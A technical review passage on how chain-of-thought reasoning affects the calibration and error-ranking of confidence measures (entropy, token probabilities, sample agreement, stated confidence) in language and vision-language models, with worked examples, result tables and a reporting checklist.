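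Calibration compares confidence with accuracy more cleanly. To compute the expected calibration error, an analyst sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with average confidence 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with average confidence 0.60 and gets 55% right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

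| Model | Calibration error, all questions (direct → reasoning) | Questions with the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 → 0.29 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 → 0.24 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 → 0.30 | 0.14 → 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

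Calibration worsened for five of the seven models across all questions, and for all seven on the questions where both prompts led to the same answer. Accuracy on those questions is identical under both prompts, so the larger calibration error can only come from the change in probabilities. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini improved overall, presumably because reasoning corrected enough of their answers to justify the extra confidence. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the overall decline may not hold for current models.

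Confidence can rise even when the trace doesn't support the answer. One question asked which option was *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The model's trace wrongly listed a slow heartbeat as a symptom, but the model then correctly chose it as the exception, with about ten percentage points more confidence than without reasoning. On a question about morality, a model argued coherently for a wrong answer and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% for answers it had reasoned out correctly. The lower probability is some sign of the mistake, but a threshold would catch it only if set above 94%.

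### Whether the least certain answers are the wrong ones

An overconfident model can still be useful if its wrong answers get lower confidence than its right ones, because a developer can set a threshold between them. Whether this works depends only on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, which Welch and colleagues tested in vision-language models.

Their main score is the prediction rejection ratio. It measures what happens to the errors if someone rejects a model's answers one by one, starting with the least certain:

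PRR = (area between the random curve and the measure's curve) / (area between the random curve and the perfect curve)

Each curve plots the remaining errors against the number of rejected answers. A ratio of 1 means that all the wrong answers are rejected first, 0 means the order is no better than random, and a negative ratio means it is worse. In a simplified example with five answers, two of them wrong, each curve shows how many errors are left after each rejection.

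| Answers rejected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Perfect order | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, right, wrong, right, right | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect order has 3 fewer errors in total than the random order, and the order in the last row has 2 fewer, so the ratio for the last row is 2/3, or about 0.67.

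The next table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each cell gives three values, first without reasoning, then with a prompt that asks for reasoning, then for a reasoning-trained version of the model. Entropy is averaged over the answer tokens, and agreement is the share of ten sampled responses that give the most common answer.

| Dataset | PRR of entropy | PRR of agreement | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
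| MathVista (maths with images) | 0.413 / 0.171 / −0.056 | 0.345 / 0.684 / 0.767 | 63.6 / 70.4 / 80.3 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert-level questions) | 0.479 / 0.376 / 0.403 | 0.107 / 0.434 / 0.455 | 38.1 / 46.0 / 56.6 |
| OK-VQA (images plus general knowledge) | 0.510 / 0.174 / 0.065 | 0.436 / 0.478 / 0.502 | 55.9 / 52.1 / 56.0 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (recognising breeds) | 0.735 / 0.205 / 0.086 | 0.525 / 0.264 / 0.223 | 79.3 / 76.2 / 77.2 |

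On MathVista, reasoning made Qwen3-VL-8B more accurate but made its entropy a much worse guide to its mistakes. For the reasoning-trained version, rejecting the answers with the highest entropy was slightly worse than rejecting answers at random. Welch and colleagues also tested three other models with and without a reasoning prompt. Across the four models, entropy's score for identifying mistakes fell with reasoning in all 16 pairings of model and dataset.

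Entropy's score may fall partly because reasoning corrects the mistakes that are easiest to spot and leaves the ones that look like right answers. That would lower the score even if entropy still measured the same thing. But it can't be the whole explanation, because on Oxford-IIIT Pet reasoning didn't reduce mistakes overall (accuracy fell by three points), and entropy's score still dropped from 0.735 to 0.205.

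The same thing happens in text-only models. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested a distilled eight-billion-parameter model on the harder part of the ARC science exam. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 67% to 88% and cut its average entropy by 93%, but the AUROC of its answer probabilities for identifying right answers fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The probabilities had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, though they were still well above chance.

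The loss can be much larger for a developer who can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested models that classify text as safe or unsafe. They set the threshold so that a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B would wrongly flag at most 1% of safe texts. It caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, but only 13.8% with reasoning. Reasoning had pushed most probabilities below 0.1 or above 0.9, so confident mistakes were mixed with confident correct answers.

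Chegini and colleagues also tracked these probabilities through the traces. In one case, the model's probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. Their average curves for wrongly flagged texts also rise steadily, but they are weaker evidence because they include only texts that the model ended up flagging, so the curves had to end high.

### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to what they call implicit answer conditioning. After a reasoning trace, an answer's high probability mostly reflects how well it fits the preceding text, and would be just as high if that text were mistaken. In one of their examples, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model's trace gradually converged on 3, which made "3" an easy token to predict.

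For an answer ŷ to a question x after a trace r, they define the change in confidence as

Δs = s(ŷ | x, r) − s(ŷ | x)

where s is a confidence score based on the answer's token probabilities. If the trace raises confidence merely by pointing to an answer, Δs should be about the same on average for right and wrong answers. On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer did rise at nearly the same rate in traces that ended right and traces that ended wrong.

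Confidence can rise by the same average amount for right and wrong answers and still rank them correctly, though. Suppose two right answers start at 0.80 and 0.70 and two wrong ones at 0.60 and 0.50. If all four rise by 0.20, the right answers still come first. Now suppose the right ones rise to 0.99 and 0.91 and the wrong ones to 0.95 and 0.55. Both groups still rise by 0.20 on average, but a wrong answer now ranks above a right one. The ranking gets worse when the size of the rise varies from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness.

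Entropy can be low even when an answer is wrong, and one reason seems to be that the trace names the answer often. Welch and colleagues found that the more often a trace mentioned the final answer, the higher that answer's probability was, even among wrong answers. Trace length doesn't explain this, since longer traces went with lower confidence.

They also produced an extreme version of the effect on 200 MathVista problems. They had a model reason and answer, then do so again with all the earlier text still in its context. After one repetition, the probability of its answer was close to 1, but the model was no more accurate.

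Two other papers report the same problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had a pre-registered plan to check token probabilities against correctness, but the probabilities were heavily biased whenever the trace had already named an option. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate emotions on a scale. Three models gave their chosen rating a probability of nearly 1 almost every time when reasoning was on, but spread their probabilities more widely with little or no reasoning.

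### Hiding the answer inside the trace

If mentions of the answer inflate its probability, hiding them should undo some of the damage. Welch and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-8B on OK-VQA, where answers are short words or phrases that are easy to find in a trace:

1. Let the model reason and answer, and keep the 3,900 questions where the trace names the final answer.
2. Replace every exact mention of that answer in the trace with a placeholder.
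3. Leave the final answer as it was, and recompute its probability after the altered trace.
4. As a control, go back to the original trace and hide the same number of randomly chosen tokens instead.

| PRR on OK-VQA | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer hidden | Random tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| Entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

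Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Hiding the answer recovered about 94% of what this measure had lost to reasoning, and about 63% of what entropy had lost. Hiding random tokens recovered much less.

This is the best evidence for implicit answer conditioning. All three versions of the trace have the same final answers, 57.7% of them correct, so a change in the model's mistakes can't explain the result. The result shows that explicit mentions of the answer caused much of the loss on these questions.

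The control is fairly weak because many randomly chosen tokens will be words like "the", which reveal little about the answer. A stricter control would hide an equal number of mentions of *other* candidate answers. The test also leaves out traces that never name the answer, where hiding explicit mentions can't have an effect.

The results on MathVista are less clear:

| PRR on MathVista | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer hidden | Random tokens hidden |
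|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.522 | 0.115 | 0.200 | −0.032 |
| Entropy | 0.526 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.010 |

Hiding the answer recovered only part of the loss, and hiding random tokens made the ranking worse. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking disrupts the structured working that a maths solution needs. If the answer is 2, hiding every 2 may also remove numbers from the calculation. Even with the answer hidden, the rest of a trace can still imply it, as "3 + 4 =" implies 7. Disrupted working would make the recovery look too small, while an implied answer would mean that some of the conditioning is still there. This test can't separate the two effects.

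### Agreement across samples

Measuring agreement across samples avoids much of the problem because each response has its own trace. It can show that different traces lead to different answers even when the model is nearly certain after each one, as in the earlier ten-trace example.

On MathVista, the score for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with prompted reasoning. Across the four models that Welch and colleagues prompted to reason, the score rose in all 12 pairings of model and dataset outside Oxford-IIIT Pet, where it fell for all four models.

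The exception probably arises because mistakes about a pet's breed come from misreading the image. If a model misjudges a cat's markings in the same way every time, ten traces will agree on the same wrong breed. Reasoning may even strengthen that agreement by adding the same textbook description of the breed to each trace. On this dataset, entropy without reasoning scored 0.735, higher than any measure Welch and colleagues took with reasoning. When reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, a developer may therefore do better to use the entropy of a direct answer, which also takes far less compute.

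High agreement doesn't give the probability that an answer is right either. Reasoning improved agreement's calibration in all 16 pairings, but Qwen3-VL-8B's calibration error was still 0.135 on MathVista and 0.336 on MMMU-Pro-Vision. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but it also distinguishes how strongly a model favours an answer from how likely that answer is to be right.

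The other drawback is the number of tokens required. The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 1,370 tokens per trace on MathVista, so ten traces come to nearly 14,000 tokens per question. *TrAC* (2026) offers a check that uses fewer tokens. It keeps the finished trace, asks the model for a short answer again, and compares that answer with the first one. It combines this comparison with the answer's probability and the uncertainty along the trace, since the probability can stay high even when the two answers differ. A second answer from the same trace can show that the trace's conclusion was unclear, but not that another trace would have reached a different conclusion.

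Agreement also looks like a weaker signal of correctness in text-only reasoning models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared it with stated confidence, a number the model writes down for how sure it is. The paper measured how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones across three reasoning models and 17 tasks.

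| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both combined, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging sample agreement and stated confidence over only two samples worked better than either signal alone with eight. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so stated confidence adds finer distinctions. The ranking of the signals varies by task. On AIME competition problems, agreement over eight samples reached 0.900, compared with 0.817 for stated confidence, though there were only 60 problems.

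Del and colleagues also found that agreement was weaker with long reasoning than with short reasoning when both used the same total number of tokens. This doesn't contradict the MathVista result, because Welch and colleagues took ten samples in each condition regardless of how many tokens they used. When the total is fixed, longer traces leave room for fewer samples.

### Why stated confidence can improve while entropy gets worse

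In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Fu and Welch. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same underlying models on six sets of questions. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". By their count, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 settings. Two of the reasoning models have identical results in the tables, probably by mistake, but leaving both out still gives 21 of 24.

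Higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 and its instruction-tuned counterpart were right about equally often (82.4% and 81.4%). But GLM-Z1 had a calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for its counterpart, and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.675.

The results are compatible because the studies measured different things:

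| Study | What counts as confidence | What they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Probability of the chosen letter | Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning |
| Welch and colleagues | Mainly answer-token probabilities and agreement | Direct answers and reasoning, prompted or trained in |
| Yoon and colleagues | A confidence band that the model writes | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning and the longer reasoning of reasoning models |

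Both groups of models in Yoon and colleagues' study reasoned in writing, so the result is about which kind of reasoning helps. It can't show how token probabilities change when a model reasons instead of answering directly.

To find out what helped, they edited the traces of one reasoning model. When they removed the alternatives it had considered and kept only the text supporting its final answer, calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no trace (0.150). AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. This fits well with implicit answer conditioning. A trace that argues for only one answer makes the model overconfident, both in the confidence it states and in its token probabilities, while a trace that also mentions alternatives and doubts gives it a reason to state lower confidence.

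Removing only phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised calibration error to 0.109 but improved AUROC to 0.837. Calibration and ranking can therefore move in opposite directions, so reporting only one of them may be misleading.

Two studies measured both token probabilities and models' own assessments of their answers on the same models. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning made token probabilities less useful at strict thresholds but modestly improved stated confidence. Token probabilities still worked much better, and on several datasets stated confidence detected no positive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. Welch and colleagues asked each model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the measure. On MathVista, its score rose from 0.473 to 0.557 with prompted reasoning but was 0.291 in the reasoning-trained model.

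More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the calibration of stated confidence either. Yoon and colleagues tried to extend reasoning traces by adding "Wait" at the end, but calibration did not consistently improve. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. As its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. Estimating other people's confidence is only loosely comparable to rating its own answers.

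Stated confidence may also measure a model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence, then decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. In the non-reasoning models, Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance (median AUROC 0.49).

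## Checking that the measure works on a given model and task

Entropy can identify most of one model's mistakes but be useless on a closely related model, so an analyst should test it on questions with known answers before drawing conclusions from it. The test should use the same prompts, answer phrase and scoring as the real comparison. The analyst should measure how much entropy varies between questions and how reliably it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones, then check whether that pattern holds for each answer the model can give, and under other decoding settings and answer formats.

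### How much entropy varies

A score that barely varies can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it makes sense to plot the scores first. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on multiple-choice questions in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. Many instruction-tuned models gave nearly all the probability to a single letter on almost every question, whether or not that letter was correct. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 left more probability on the other letters.

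A low calibration error can hide this problem. If a model gives every answer a probability of 0.95 and gets 95% of them right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 5% it got wrong.

Müller and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss and Magistral settle on an option early in their reasoning. However, letter probabilities measured after the trace can't show when a model settled. Scalena and colleagues took measurements along the trace and found that GPT-OSS 20B's largest jump in confidence came nearer the middle, at least where reasoning helped.

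### A signal that disappears between two versions of a model

Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, gave four vision-language models the same 1,000 questions from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in an image. Half the objects were present. The absent ones often appear alongside objects that were in the image, and were chosen to elicit wrong "yes" answers. Singal averaged full-vocabulary entropy over the answer tokens. The AUROCs below cover only "yes" answers and measure how well entropy ranked incorrect ones above correct ones.

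| Model | Accuracy | No clear answer | False "yes" answers | AUROC, answer entropy | AUROC, entropy within the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 87.4% | 0% | 51 | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71.0% | 22% | 34 | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 86.4% | 1% | 35 | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B | 87.2% | 1% | 40 | 0.675 | 0.608 |

InternVL3 wrote a trace for only half the questions. Its last figure covers that half, where answer entropy scored 0.602.

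Answer entropy predicted false "yes" answers very well in the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL but not at all in the Thinking version. The drop is too large to be chance, since a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.84 to 0.96 for Instruct and 0.39 to 0.59 for Thinking.

Singal attributes the whole drop to the reasoning trace, but the two versions also had different training. They didn't answer the same questions either, because the Thinking version gave no clear answer to 221 of them. If those questions were the hardest for it, the comparison may have left out the false answers most likely to have high entropy. A tighter test would run the Thinking version with an empty trace and with a normal one, and compare only the questions it answered both times.

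### The yes/no confound

When Singal scored the Thinking version's "yes" and "no" answers together, the AUROC for detecting a false "yes" fell to 0.392, well below chance. The model was more confident when it answered "yes" than when it answered "no", whether or not it was right, so its false "yes" answers had lower entropy than most of its "no" answers.

Singal's percentages imply that the other answers consisted of about 401 correct "yes" answers and 344 "no" answers. The combined AUROC is the average of two comparisons, weighted by those counts:

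0.392 = (401 × 0.492 + 344 × x) / 745

Solving for x gives about 0.28, so a false "yes" had higher entropy than a "no" answer only 28% of the time. Someone who sent the highest-entropy answers to a human would mostly send "no" answers and would catch fewer false "yes" answers than if they chose at random.

The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for each answer. The same applies to multiple-choice letters, since a model may be more confident whenever it picks A. A developer could also set one threshold for "yes" and another for "no" in a deployed system, because the split requires only the model's own answer, not the correct one. Singal treats the split as a diagnostic that can't be used in deployment, on the grounds that the correct label is unknown there.

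Combining benchmarks can cause a similar error. Singal also tested the Thinking version on HallusionBench, which has questions about illusions, charts and edited images, and then pooled the "yes" answers from both benchmarks.

| AUROC among "yes" answers | POPE | HallusionBench | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy | 0.492 | 0.662 | 0.432 |
| Entropy within the trace | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.786 |
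| Trace length | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.776 |

Every pooled score lies outside the range of the two scores it combines. About 30% of the "yes" answers were false on HallusionBench, compared with 8% on POPE, and HallusionBench traces were much longer. Even correct "yes" answers on HallusionBench followed traces averaging 176 tokens, while false ones on POPE followed traces averaging 74. Trace length therefore partly indicates which benchmark a question came from, and the benchmark predicts the error rate. Singal gives a narrow interval of 0.745 to 0.825 for the pooled trace entropy, but more data can't correct for mixing the benchmarks.

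### Few errors, and some that aren't errors

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, which is usually the errors. With 34 false "yes" answers and about 400 true ones, the confidence interval is roughly ±0.10, and halving its width would take about four times as many errors. GLM's scores of 0.716 and 0.759 are therefore too close to rank without a confidence interval for their difference. InternVL3's scores of 0.602 and 0.608 are based on 17 false answers, and Singal makes no claim about which is better.

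Wrong labels matter more when errors are rare. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel POPE's images. Among the tempting questions that POPE marks "no", 2.2% should have been "yes" and 7.3% were ambiguous. In a sample of 500 such questions, that is about 11 wrong labels and 37 ambiguous ones. When a model correctly spots an object the original annotators missed, its answer is counted as a false "yes", so wrong labels could account for a sizeable share of the 34 to 51 errors in Singal's counts.

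In *SpecLook* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run vision-language agents, correcting the labels raised the AUROC of one reliability score from 0.805 to 0.896, although the model's answers and their scores did not change. Anyone validating entropy should at least look through the confident errors by hand.

### Why a score at chance doesn't prove early commitment

Singal interprets the Thinking version's 0.492 as a sign that the model fully commits before the answer token, which leaves almost no variation in entropy. AUROC can't establish this because it depends only on the order of the readings. Here are two invented models, each with two right and two wrong answers:

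| | Entropy of right answers, bits | Entropy of wrong answers, bits | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.003, 0.004 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5 |

Model 1's entropy is always near zero but still ranks the answers perfectly, while Model 2's entropy is often high but useless for finding errors. A score near 0.5 could also come from wrong labels, confident misreadings of the image, or uncertainty about how to format the answer.

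Even answer-token entropy close to zero would show only that the model had settled on its answer by the end of the reasoning trace. An AUROC for errors tests only whether entropy is useful for finding mistakes. An analyst who wants to use entropy to measure commitment should also test whether it predicts a different outcome, such as whether the answer stays the same when the model writes a new trace.

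### Decoding and answer format

All of Singal's results use greedy decoding. Singal suggests that random sampling might restore the signal in answer entropy and calls this the most useful experiment still to run. But answer entropy can be close to zero after every sampled trace, as in the earlier ten-trace example.

*Don't Blink* offers some evidence, because it tested the same Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking at a temperature of 0.7, along with a smaller version and a newer GLM model. It measured the entropy gap between right and wrong answers with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In the table, a positive number means wrong answers had higher entropy. Each cell gives the result for the answer tokens, then for the full response, which includes the trace.

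| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 0.54 / 1.46 | −0.03 / 1.01 | −0.83 / 0.90 |
| MathVista | 0.08 / 0.64 | 0.11 / 0.61 | −0.15 / 1.04 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.57 / 0.54 | 0.49 / 0.90 | −0.25 / 0.79 |

Sampling didn't make answer entropy useful for the 8B model on HallusionBench or MathVista, though there was a moderate signal on MMMU-Pro. With GLM on HallusionBench, the signal was strong but reversed, since wrong answers averaged 0.055 bits and right ones 0.096. HallusionBench questions are yes/no, so the reversal could have happened because GLM was more confident in one of the two answers than the other. Splitting the results by answer would test this.

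Answer format may explain part of the contrast between Singal's models. GLM-4.1V wraps its "yes" or "no" in several formatting markers, and Singal's average includes their entropy. If the markers always had zero entropy, they would lower the average without changing the ranking. If their entropy varied, they could add noise or supply the signal. Measuring entropy only at the "yes" or "no" token, after the same answer phrase in each model, would remove this difference.

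Token limits and exclusions can also change the result. On HallusionBench, 231 of the Thinking version's responses had no clear answer within 512 tokens, and 112 of them gave one when Singal raised the limit to 1,024. *Don't Blink* dropped responses that didn't finish normally, which removed 125 of 300 for the smallest model on MMMU-Pro, most of them stuck in loops. Unfinished responses probably come from harder questions, which would make the remaining sample easier than the benchmark.

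### Entropy within the trace

The *Don't Blink* results are a good reason to measure entropy over the whole response, since full-response entropy was higher for wrong answers in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. When predictors of correctness were fitted on one benchmark and tested on another, those using full-response entropy also did better than those using answer entropy in 16 of 18 cases.

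Singal's results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. In a pilot with 300 open-ended questions about images, trace entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.680, against 0.595 for answer entropy. Trace entropy did much better on free-form answers (0.733 against 0.467), but the two were about equal on numerical ones (0.676 against 0.682).

A developer should compare trace entropy with trace length, which takes no extra computation to measure. On POPE the two had a correlation of 0.70, and length was better at detecting false "yes" answers. Singal also used length in a filter for the Thinking version. Rejecting responses with no clear answer raised accuracy from 71.0% to 91.1%, and then rejecting the longest 20% of the remaining traces raised it only to 93.8%, with 62.7% of the questions answered. The Instruct version, which doesn't reason first, was right 96.7% of the time on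 a similar share of questions when filtered by answer entropy, so it was the better choice on this task.

Entropy within the trace doesn't reliably distinguish correct from incorrect reasoning across models and tasks either. *ERR+* (2026) found that it fell more sharply in correct maths traces than in incorrect ones across several reasoning models. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that it fell at similar rates in both when Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base worked on competition problems. One reason it can fail is that it measures uncertainty about the next token, and the model may only be choosing between two ways of phrasing the same step. For the same reason, low trace entropy isn't evidence that the model has settled on an answer.

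### Dependence on training

The conflicting results may come partly from how the models were trained. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) averaged entropy over the whole response on GPQA Diamond. Wrong answers had clearly higher entropy in two GPT-OSS models and in Qwen3-30B, with Cohen's d between 0.72 and 0.82. In Llama 3.3 70B, an older instruction-tuned model, entropy averaged 0.255 bits for wrong answers and 0.242 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance (d = 0.19, p = 0.23).

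Sharma and Chopra conclude that the signal comes from advanced post-training. One Llama model is weak evidence for this, because it also differs from the others in size, age and pretraining data. Singal found a better signal in the instruction-tuned model, which seems to contradict their result, but Singal's score for that model covered only the answer tokens.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same maths problems. One learned from correct traces written by a larger model, one was trained with reinforcement learning, and one wrote its own traces while the larger model guided every token. The paper's confidence score is higher when the next-token distribution is more concentrated.

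| Version | AUROC of confidence before the trace | Accuracy, vote over all traces | Accuracy, vote over the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Trained on correct traces | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Own traces, guided by the larger model | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The AUROCs measure how well confidence predicted which problems a version would solve by majority vote. After reinforcement learning, confidence before the trace tended to be higher on problems the version would fail to solve, but confidence over the finished trace was useful for choosing between answers. The guided version showed the reverse, and late in its traces, confidence became higher in wrong traces than in right ones. A threshold tuned on one version could therefore make another version perform worse.

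The readings before the trace come from the first token of the response, so they reflect the model's certainty about how to start writing, not about the answer. Forcing an answer at the same point might give a different result. All the problems were mathematical, and all the versions came from one model.

### When the model misreads the image

With images, a model can be certain because it has misread something. *Don't Blink* found that the models' attention to the parts of an image that held the evidence fell between the start of the trace and the end of the answer. This happened in every pairing of model and benchmark, with average drops of 57 to 91%. In one example, GLM answered two nearly identical questions about maps with similar confidence (87.2% and 90.2%). It got the second right, but on the first, which used an altered map, it relied on what it expected to see.

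Some of that decline is unavoidable, because the text competing for attention grows with every token. The decline isn't always harmful either, since a model that has copied the numbers from a diagram may no longer need to attend to it. On MMMU-Pro, confident answers with little attention to the image were wrong 15 to 40 percentage points more often than other confident answers, while on MathVista none of them were wrong. These groups typically had only two to eight answers each. *Don't Blink* also acknowledges that attention only correlates with what the model uses.

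Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Think Once*, describe how entropy can stay low when a model misreads something at the start, such as an axis label. Each later step can follow logically from the mistake, so every token is easy to predict. They drew eight short answers to each problem in MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, and weighted the votes by token confidence. This improved on a simple majority vote by at most 0.6 points. A probe on the model's hidden states distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.86 in models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters.

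The contrast isn't clean, because the probe also received seven token-confidence features, including the entropy of the first token, so its AUROC doesn't isolate the hidden states. Votes weighted by the probe beat the simple majority by only 0.9 to 1.3 points, and part of that gain came from cutting off answers stuck in loops. The results fit the explanation about misread images, but a direct test would compare entropy on answers that people had checked for misreadings.

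Repeated sampling can miss a misreading that recurs every time, as probably happened with the pet breeds. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds slight random noise to the image before each of ten samples and measures how far the answers differ in meaning. In one case, a model kept calling a bag a "pouch", but with noise it also answered "bag" and "pocket". On a benchmark of deliberately misleading images, the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-VL's errors was 0.537 with average token entropy, 0.728 with semantic entropy and 0.826 with the noise method. Some other gains were tiny, such as Gemma3's on another misleading set (0.660 to 0.665), so this method needs validating too.

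### What to report

A reader can judge or repeat an entropy comparison if the write-up includes:

- the entropy formula, its unit, and whether it covers the whole vocabulary or only the valid answers
- the exact tokens scored, and the total probability of the valid answers
- the full text of every prompt, inserted trace and answer phrase
- the model version, decoding settings, token limit and number of traces per question
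- the number of responses excluded from each condition, and the reasons
- accuracy and the number of errors beside every entropy figure, split by the answer given
- intervals for each benchmark separately, computed by resampling whole questions
- the result of a second measure, such as forced answers along the trace, agreement across samples or noise added to the image
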